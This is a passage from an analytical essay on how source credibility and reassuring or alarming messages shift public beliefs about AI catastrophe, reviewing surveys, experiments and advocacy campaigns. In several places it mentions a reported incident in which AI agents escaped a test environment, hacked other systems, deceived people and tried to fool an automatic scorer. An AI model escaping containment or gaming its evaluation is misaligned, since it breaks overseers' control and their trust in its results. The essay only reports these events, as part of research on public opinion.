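Readers may also discount a message properly and then forget why. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on questions such as whether atomic submarines were feasible. They attributed each article to a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for some students and to a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, for others. Immediately afterwards, the articles had changed far more opinions among students given a trusted source. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared, partly because students given a distrusted source now agreed with the article more than they had at first.

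Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Herbert Kelman and Hovland's 1953 paper, *"Reinstatement" of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change*, found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. People still had some memory of the source but no longer connected it with the claim.

Later researchers often failed to reproduce the effect. G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) combined the results in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found that the effect is most likely when the arguments are convincing in themselves and people learn that the source is unreliable only after reading them. People who know this from the start seem to argue with the message as they read, so it persuades them less later.

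A list on a company's own website shows the company's name at the top, which should make a sleeper effect less likely. The effect is more likely when readers find an article convincing and only later learn who funded it. People who hear the claim about shovels and tractors from a friend who doesn't mention ITIF can't discount it for coming from ITIF.

### Advocacy groups have interests too

Groups that warn about AI depend on donations, and many of their donors give because they are worried. Their staff's careers and reputations would suffer if the danger turned out to be small. People who already fear AI are also more likely to apply for jobs at these groups, so a sincere group could still have the knowledge bias that Eagly and colleagues described.

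A warning from the hypothetical group in the table should raise a reader's estimate from 10% to about 12%. The company's reassurance should lower it by roughly the same small amount. The company stands to earn far more money than the group, but that doesn't affect the calculation, which depends on how often each would say the same thing if the truth were different. An unpaid campaigner with strong convictions may be more predictable than a well-paid engineer. Real groups also differ. The Future of Life Institute calls it a myth that we know superhuman AI will arrive this century, which weakens its own case for urgency. Readers should trust it somewhat more for that concession, just as Walster's students trusted the criminal who argued for stronger prosecutors.

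Researchers don't always apply the same standard to both sides. The trials by Maani and colleagues counted Balance North East, which supplied the text likening alcohol to tobacco, as an independent source. It was independent of the drinks industry but not neutral about alcohol. *Behold the merchants of doubt!* points out that it is a publicly funded pressure group that campaigns for minimum prices and bans on advertising.

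Assessors are not automatically neutral either, so it makes more sense to ask how independent they are than whether they are independent at all. METR's investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the Hugging Face attack, and an organisation that wants access to the next incident has a reason not to offend the company. METR's report was unflattering, which is some evidence that this reason had little influence.

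### Whom people trust about AI

Polls can show how much people distrust companies before hearing from them, but not how much they discount a particular message. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey.

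Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five people in Britain aren't fans of the AI giants. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. So an AI company's name on a reassuring message should put readers off less than a tobacco company's would.

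Americans view AI scientists more negatively overall than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a 2025 study by Dror Walter and three colleagues. The study used a nationally representative panel and compared the three groups on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct errors, and benefit to society. The difference came mainly from one part of prudence, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that perceptions did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as people encountered AI more often.

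So AI scientists stand out to the public mainly because people doubt their foresight, not their honesty. That doubt makes it harder for readers to accept Atkinson's final argument, that people would build human-level machines only if the machines were largely safe, because it relies on trust in that foresight. Disclosing who funds the scientists would not address the public's main complaint either.

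Views of AI scientists depend less on politics than views of climate scientists do. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), based on a survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025, similarly found that AI is not a polarised issue, although trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind varies by party. If AI became a partisan issue, people might judge an AI expert by political allegiance, which is a poor guide to whether the expert is right.

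Politicians don't have much credibility on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few Americans think either major party is better at handling AI, and that 67% disapprove of President Trump's handling of it. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The question was about rules rather than whom people believe, but the answers suggest that most Americans don't want companies to be the only judges of their own safety.

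In a 2023 survey of Americans, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). Trust may make reassurance more effective, but people who already like AI may also be readier to trust the companies that make it. A single survey can't tell these explanations apart, but an experiment could do so by attributing the same message to different sources.

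Even where distrust is widespread, people may discount a source's claims too little or too much. The Australians who heard the drinks industry's spokesperson already had a low opinion of the industry, yet their support for the policies still fell by about a point. On the other hand, someone who dismisses everything an AI company says would also dismiss OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, which were hardly in its commercial interest. Those admissions deserve more weight than a routine reassurance, though somewhat less than if OpenAI had volunteered them with no outside investigators looking at the records.

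## How do reassuring and alarming messages about AI compare?

No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI company's list of myths about AI catastrophe and then measured their beliefs. A few studies do compare reassuring and alarming messages about AI, but most concern jobs, energy or schools, and none used reassurance from an AI company. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, came close to such a test. They showed people headlines about either AI's benefits or its existential dangers and asked everyone about existential risk, but their text gives figures only for the alarming headlines.

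The closest thing to a test of an industry script comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal Americans heard a "techno-optimistic" script and another in favour of safety rules. Participants didn't believe many of the optimistic script's promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The safety script did much better, especially once it mentioned the Hugging Face attack.

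Engagious reports no numbers and says the optimistic script contained "a wide variety of weak arguments". A company would presumably write a better script. The script also seems to have promised benefits, whereas an entry like Atkinson's denies a danger.

### Greener buildings and Ireland's electricity

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a larger and more careful comparison with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that using AI in every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses, and that AI worldwide could eventually use as much as the Netherlands or Sweden. Each text credited its figures to either a scientist or a news article, and a control group read neither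 text.

Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised ratings by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered them by 29.4.

The negative text seems to have moved people more, but the difference is less certain than it looks. Ratings started slightly above zero, so they had more room to fall than to rise. The positive text moved them about 22% of the available distance, and the negative text about 27%. Judging from the published standard errors, two texts with equal effects would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

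The results for other questions do not all favour alarm.

| Outcome | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over a traditional one | +11.2 | +2.3 (not significant) |
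| Plans to use chatbots more | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | −4.1 (not significant) |

The first row shows spillover, since neither text discussed humanity's prospects. Only the negative text had a detectable effect there, and that effect shrinks to −7.7 without adjusting for participants' backgrounds. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the positive text was about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general and named ChatGPT. A claim about AI in general has more bearing on what AI will do to humanity. Similarly, the positive text had the larger effect for the subsidies and thermostats because it was about those products.

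Brodeur and colleagues sum up the results on thermostats as "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". That holds for household appliances, but the negative text put people off chatbots. The subscription result would be most useful to marketers, because people who had read about efficient buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot unrelated to heating.

The cited source made little difference. The positive text raised environmental ratings by 20.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 20.7 when it cited a news article, and the negative text lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4. This is compatible with the evidence that people discount interested sources, because neither source had an obvious stake in the answer. The same text about buildings might well have had less effect if it had come from a company that sells AI thermostats.

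Both texts also made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by four or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. Perhaps the figures showed them how much they hadn't known. This may count against the worry that one-sided messages make people too sure of themselves, though feeling informed is different from being confident in an estimate. These texts also presented estimates and scenarios, and a text that opened with the word "myth" might have made people feel more informed.

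Neither text gave readers enough information to judge AI's overall effect on the environment. The positive text gave savings as percentages of the energy US buildings use, while the negative text compared AI's energy use with that of whole countries. The negative text's highest projection, 134 terawatt-hours a year, sounds large next to Sweden's electricity use but is roughly half a percent of the world's. Both texts contained real evidence, so some change in readers' views in each direction was reasonable, but the experiment can't show how much change the evidence justified.

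### When both sides cover the same ground

A 2025 experiment in the journal Science Communication avoided the mismatch between buildings and AI in general. In May 2024, its researchers gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects. On education, for example, one described personalised teaching and the other the risk that students might never learn to write. A control group of 1,330 people read only a definition of AI, while 829 read about benefits and 877 about risks.

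On a seven-point scale, the benefits article improved people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points, while the risks article worsened them by 0.80. The benefits article raised support for developing AI further by 0.24, and the risks article lowered it by 0.67. Only the risks article changed views on regulation, increasing support for it. It was also the only one to reduce confidence that science solves more problems than it creates.

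In groups this large, chance is unlikely to explain why one article moved expectations twice as far as the other, but a flaw in the design might. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its hurried members stayed in. If the careful readers who remained were already 0.2 points more pessimistic about AI than the control group as a whole, two articles that each moved people by 0.6 points would appear to have moved them by 0.4 and 0.8, which is what the experiment found. The control group includes careful people too, so the gap between careful and hurried people would have to be larger than 0.2. There's no particular reason to expect such a gap, but the comparison with the control group can't rule it out. The articles may also differ in the strength of their claims, even though they cover the same subjects.

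In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested a balanced message as well as optimistic and pessimistic ones. In late 2024, they had 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read either one of these messages, presented as a fictional politician's statement about AI, automation and the economy, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0.

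Here too the question favours alarm, because the optimistic politician promised policies to *promote* AI, which gave readers convinced by the statement a reason to want intervention. A fairer comparison uses the arguments people wrote when asked why politicians should or should not act. The optimistic statement increased the share who made pro-market arguments by 8.3 percentage points, and the pessimistic one increased the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1. The pessimistic statement still had the larger effect, but by less than the first question implies.

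Both kinds of statement mainly affected people who started with the opposite view. Optimistic statements made pessimists less worried about jobs and less keen on intervention, while the pessimistic and balanced statements mostly raised optimists' worries about jobs. A myth-busting list might therefore affect anxious readers most, provided they read it.

These effects did not last. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed, so people had plenty of other reasons to change their political views. Still, the effect of a single reassuring or alarming statement was evidently too weak to persist through those events.

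Alarming messages have generally swayed people somewhat more than reassuring ones, at least on everyday subjects, but in each experiment something other than the alarm itself could plausibly explain the difference. Companies can repeat a message far more often than an experimenter can, so a small disadvantage for reassurance in each reading may not matter much to them.

### Arguments and counterarguments about catastrophe

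Only one set of surveys that included reassuring messages asked people for a probability of catastrophe, and it was informal. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, questioned about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. According to the group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read an argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

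AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version of the argument about capable machines with the wrong goals. It then lists counterarguments, including that it's unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

When the surveys included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, presumably percentage points.

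The first result is lopsided enough to take seriously despite the tiny sample. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries. The second result is weaker, because about 100 people went up and 75 went down, and chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. AI Impacts also changed the survey between rounds instead of randomly assigning who saw counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed.

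Of the messages tested in these studies, an argument followed by counterarguments came closest to the content of a myth-list entry on catastrophe. Unlike Atkinson's entry, it gave the worried side's reasons properly and called the reply a counterargument instead of reality. People still mostly became less worried, so a company may be able to reassure readers without the "myth" label or the joke about the sandwich.

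The drop does not prove distortion either. Most people have met the idea of AI destroying humanity, if only in films, but far fewer have met a considered reply to it. For people who had not, the counterarguments were new evidence, and it was sensible to lower their estimates. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a response, which would show whether people were weighing the points or just siding with whichever came last.

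Battiston and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Their balanced statement pushed people towards intervention, as did the pessimistic one. Presenting both sides evidently changes beliefs, and the direction varies with the subject and the wording.

How people entered their answers in the AI Impacts surveys also affected the results. Some typed a number, some used a slider and some chose a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to land on the same number twice. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates even before reading an argument, possibly because options marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable. Layout alone can therefore change an estimate of catastrophe, which matters when interpreting a change of 1.3 in the average after people read an argument.

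Across the methods, the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. Some answers were hard to explain. One person rated an argument that AI is dangerous four out of five, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

### Does a better argument move people further?

The AI Impacts surveys included a rough version of the evidence test. Some people read a control argument whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but AI Impacts introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. People who weigh evidence should have ignored it, but it was the third most compelling of the eleven arguments.

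The music argument's high rating may be less damning than it sounds, because AI probably will contribute to music and someone could rate the argument highly on that basis. Changes in probability are a better measure, and the music argument ranked third from the bottom on these. The arguments that AI Impacts thought weakest also did roughly worst, which weakly suggests that people responded to quality. But the 500 people were spread over eleven arguments, so each argument had only about 45 readers. At the overall rates, about nine of those readers would raise their probability and seven would lower it, so two or three changed answers could reorder much of the ranking.

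The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments. AI Impacts wrote that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, with 5% as an example. Commenters noticed that the argument probably failed because 5% was lower than many readers' own estimates. Someone who starts at 11% and trusts experts should lower their estimate on learning this. AI Impacts intended the argument to alarm people, but it reassured these readers, whose response may have been one of the more rational ones in the survey.

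The blog Slate Star Codex ran an older experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). Reading a long essay on AI risk raised people's concern by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. No essay did much better than the others, which could mean that the essays were equally good or that readers responded more to the topic than to the reasoning.

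Wording seems to matter less than content. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people neutral articles about AI in two versions. One described how AI systems "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made no substantial difference to readers' views on questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI, but separate articles about severe dangers shifted views considerably. The study tested a single reading session, so small effects could still build up over years of headlines.

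No study has varied the quality of a reassuring argument in the same way. The texts about efficient buildings and better schools were each tested in only one version, and AI Impacts didn't compare good counterarguments with bad ones. So there is weak evidence that alarming messages shift people's views slightly more when the argument is better, but no evidence on whether this is true of reassuring messages. An irrelevant reply, such as that AI will help doctors read scans, might lower people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe as much as a good reason to expect that engineers can keep control of AI.

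## What do warnings from advocacy groups do to beliefs about catastrophe?

Nearly everyone who has tested a warning about AI catastrophe has found that it leaves people somewhat more worried. The added worry may not be distortion, because a warning can contain good reasons that are new to its readers. But people who want the warnings to work ran many of the tests, and few tests have a comparison group that would show whether readers learned something or only gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

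The largest tests used news stories, not campaign material. In the first half of 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with a few opening lines each, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

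The headlines about existential danger raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was only about 3% of the range and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

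Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone can believe that AI is capable of causing a harm and still doubt that it ever will. The researchers noticed this and later asked about likelihood separately, but the effect they report for catastrophe is on perceived capability. Their experiments therefore show that a few headlines make AI seem more powerful, but show less clearly that the headlines make catastrophe seem more likely.

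In a 2023 study for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of threats to human survival, Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 Americans and Dutch people news articles or videos about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. But everyone saw a warning and answered the same question before and after it, so participants could easily guess that the researchers hoped their estimates would rise. Georgiadis also reported that awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, but that measure counts rises without subtracting falls, so ordinary wavering between the two questionnaires would increase it.

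The Slate Star Codex experiment of 2016 is older but better designed. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them one of four essays on AI risk or a placebo essay about whether we live in a simulation. The half-point rise in concern faded by about a third within a month, and all four groups were still more concerned than the placebo group. But 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second. If the people who were unconvinced by the essays were the ones who skipped the second survey, the effect would look more durable than it was. One commenter pointed out that fans of the blog might also have agreed with the essays to be polite.

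Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. On average, people's belief that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8 out of ten, and their belief that it would defeat humanity if it did rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The essays stressed different steps, but he found little sign that each essay mainly strengthened belief in its own. He suspected that people who became more worried in general had raised their answers at every step, which would mean they were not judging each claim on its evidence. The data were too noisy for him to be sure.

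### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics object that warnings about extinction might distract people from the risks AI poses now. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test whether this spillover occurs.

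The experiments showed no consistent sign that existential headlines distracted people from present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, they lowered ratings of how serious the impact of those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, that rating rose by 0.11 points. Judging from the published P-value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

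*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts the result for individual readers, who can worry about two things at once. It leaves open whether talk of extinction shifts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. An experiment on newspaper readers can't settle that, because a research funder with a fixed budget has to choose between concerns.

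### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that such AI would cause human extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions.

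Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. One of them was also the event's main speaker. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The average probability these 89 people gave to catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
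|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it is safer to say only that there was no rise. Learning would explain the pattern among everyone else, since people who already know an argument have little to gain from hearing it. But the same pattern would appear if newcomers were less able to notice what a persuasive speaker had left out. The industry texts on alcohol and tobacco also had their largest effect on people who knew little, and that is not taken as evidence that those readers learned the most.

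Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so these figures are not forecasts of what will happen. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 60% and still put the overall chance of catastrophe at 20%. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median answer at the start was already 40–60%. The median AI researcher in 2023 had said 5% to a question without the added assumption.

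The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of being asked twice, or of sitting in a room where the speaker had just made his case. Forty people took only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the rise among those who stayed overstates the effect.

The size of the change is not suspicious in itself. To justify moving from the 40–60% answer to the 60–80% one, a person would need evidence about 2.3 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. A serious argument they had never heard could be that strong.

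The direction is harder to defend. Before hearing evidence, a well-calibrated person cannot expect it to raise or lower their estimate on average, because they should then have changed the estimate already. Suppose someone at 50% thinks there is a 70% chance that a talk will be good enough to raise them to 60%. A disappointing talk should then lower them to about 27%, so that the average is still 50%. People who buy a ticket to a talk arguing that everyone will die already know roughly what the speaker will conclude, so only the quality of the argument can surprise them.

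One evening can't show that an audience broke this rule, because everyone heard the same talk and it may have been better than they expected. A long series of warnings that nearly all raised estimates would be stronger evidence. The average estimate also rose in Georgiadis's study and in the main round of the AI Impacts surveys, but when AI Impacts added counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. Someone who responded this way to both kinds of message would end up agreeing with whoever spoke last. But real people haven't thought through every argument in advance, so an argument may surprise a newcomer even if it wouldn't surprise an ideal reasoner.

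### Learning or false confidence?

People at the Harvard event also became surer of their answers. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. Average confidence rose most, by 0.80 points, among people who had known only a little about the subject. Those who raised their probability also tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of "greater clarity" and as consistent with people updating their beliefs.

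This is partly right. A person who has never thought about AI catastrophe is guessing, and an hour of arguments and objections gives them a basis for an answer. Someone whose estimate held up against Kestin's counterarguments has reason to trust it more, even if the number did not change. Confidence that never rose with information would also be badly calibrated.

But people's confidence in a probability should depend on how much further evidence could change it. The newcomers had just changed their estimates by an average of 12 points in an hour. They had heard the case from one of its most committed advocates, and the objections from a moderator rather than from someone who had spent years developing the opposite view. They should have expected an hour with a capable sceptic to move their estimates again, possibly a long way back. The scale's top answer describes a "firm, unchangeable view",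 which no single talk about a contested forecast could justify.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the two sides read far more than anyone could hear in an evening and still disagreed widely. A newcomer who learned of that result would have good reason to be less sure of any estimate, including their own. Some of this audience's added confidence probably came from learning, but a rise of 0.80 among the people with the least background looks larger than an hour can justify. Kestin and Soares didn't ask what range of probabilities people found plausible, or what they thought other experts believed. Either answer would have helped settle how much of the added confidence was justified.

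### Experts who hardly moved

Field included a small experiment in his survey of 111 AI experts. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The control was a *WIRED* article about the malicious use of AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

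Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the change was about equally small for each text. Only 87 people continued past the reading, roughly 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect.

He suggests that the experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. Their free-text answers suggest another explanation, that they had objections the readings didn't answer. One expert complained that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another that it contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A text that doesn't answer a reader's objection shouldn't change that reader's mind. The experts rated Russell's sober piece the most convincing of the four, but it did not detectably change their beliefs more than the others did.

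Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. He infers that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. His experiment gives that inference little support, since reading about the danger did not make the experts reliably more concerned, though they read for only five minutes. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its dangers, which would produce the same correlation.

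### Messages designed to mobilise

For about a decade, donors who feared AI catastrophe spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Campaigners have since turned to social media creators to reach the general public, and several groups have tried to find out which messages work.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The two lead researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI, and another works at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Each participant saw four messages at a time, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last of the six themes, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

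This ranking only compares the messages with each other. The warnings about extinction came last, but people may still have believed them, and the warnings might have changed their estimates. Each theme had only three messages, so the extinction theme might have ranked higher with three better sentences.

The ranking also doesn't show which dangers are real. A false message, such as a claim that chatbots had already eliminated half of all jobs, would have risen to the top if people had found it compelling. An accurate warning could rank low because people found it unconvincing. To test accuracy, researchers would have to compare the evidence with what people believed after the message, which isn't necessary for choosing a slogan.

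Trippenbach and colleagues go further and recommend using a known bias, the availability heuristic, which leads people to judge events more common when examples come easily to mind. They accept that stories about teenagers who died by suicide after talking to chatbots may lead people to overestimate how often this happens, but still recommend such stories for raising public interest in AI policy, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that relies on people overestimating a danger fails the evidence test by design, even though these deaths were real and may well justify regulation.

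Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a smaller test. He had 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives, each read one of four short warnings, and 79% said it had increased their concern. That figure is nearly useless as a measure of the change because he asked them directly how the reading had changed their views and gave nobody a neutral text. A story about gradually losing control scored higher than an explanation of why machines might pursue harmful goals. With 25 readers per text, the difference could easily be chance, but if it held up, it would suggest that stories persuade people more than reasons do.

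Engagious tested more than slogans in its focus groups in July and August 2026. The July script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard about. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people who had seen catastrophe as conjecture began to find it plausible.

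The attack is the material in these tests that most plausibly counts as evidence, so some increase in concern was justified. How much was justified depends on what people heard. Engagious's outline of the script includes a model escaping its test environment, hacking others and deceiving people. It omits that OpenAI shut the tests down and that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, so "deception" could easily mislead listeners. The August script also said that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the attack was not the only change.

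The order of the script also matters, because it began with jobs, data centres and harm to children to build credibility for its claims about catastrophe. A speaker who is right about electricity bills may deserve a little more trust in general, but electricity bills are not evidence about extinction. Using agreement on one to win agreement on the other is an attempt to produce spillover.

Real events may have done more to draw attention to the danger than any of these messages. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) reports that 34% of about 300 Americans named AI when asked to list three possible causes of human extinction, up from 24% in December 2025 and 7% in December 2022. The post attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to news coverage of AI systems that slipped out of control. But the question measures only what comes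 to mind, so someone who lists AI third may still think it extremely unlikely to kill everyone.

### When fear makes people look away

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that talk of extinction fails because people avoid reminders of their own death. Health researchers have studied that reaction since 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against frightening messages. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that some people stop paying attention, some turn against the speaker, and some forget or play down the threat.

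How people respond to a warning usually depends on whether they see a remedy, according to a leading theory summarised in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026). If a threat seems serious and people believe they can do something effective about it, they deal with the danger, for example by looking for information. If they see no remedy, they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the message or deciding that the threat is exaggerated.

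The evidence on how well frightening messages work is mixed. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) describes decades of debate among researchers. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to seek information. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found that the frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

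A frightened person can get a vaccine, but nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe alone. A warning about AI catastrophe is therefore more likely to produce avoidance, unless it offers people something to do, such as supporting a law. Critics of alarm usually fear that warnings will make people overestimate the danger, but avoidance would make people lower their estimates without any evidence that the danger was smaller. One commenter on the Slate Star Codex results described a school friend who became a climate sceptic because he found climate change too terrifying to think about.

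In the experiments on AI, average estimates of the risk rose, so avoidance can't have been the main reaction among people who finished. But the people most inclined to avoid a warning are also the most likely to abandon a survey or skip the talk, so these studies would have missed them.

### Is strong language accurate?

Advocates answer the charge of alarmism by arguing that if catastrophe is likely, strong language describes it correctly, and softening the warning to sound respectable misleads the audience. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges people to say what they actually believe about the danger, "loudly and often".

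Suppose the true chance of catastrophe were 90%. Under the logarithmic score, a reader whom a polite warning left at 5% would have an expected extra penalty of about 2.4 nats, compared with only 0.14 for a reader whom a blunt warning pushed to 99%. If the true chance were 5%, the extra penalty would be about 4.2 nats after the blunt warning and zero after the polite one. The reply is therefore correct if the risk is high, but informed people disagree about whether it is.

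Soares sincerely believes his warning, but that solves only part of the problem. "I think this will probably kill us" accurately reports his belief, and listeners can weigh it against what other informed people believe. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" states the same forecast as a fact, and a newcomer can't tell from it that anyone well informed disagrees. It fails the confidence test for the same reason as the label "myth" on Atkinson's list.

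Soares also advises speakers on their manner, arguing that listeners pick up on social cues. A speaker who seems ashamed of the belief invites them to dismiss it, while one who treats the threat as obvious and serious makes them more likely to believe it is. He is probably right about the effect. Dropping a needless apology removes a cue that had nothing to do with the evidence, but treating the threat as obvious adds another. Listeners can learn something from a speaker's confidence when it comes from knowledge, but much less once speakers adopt it because it persuades.

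## Are AI companies' own warnings information or advertising?

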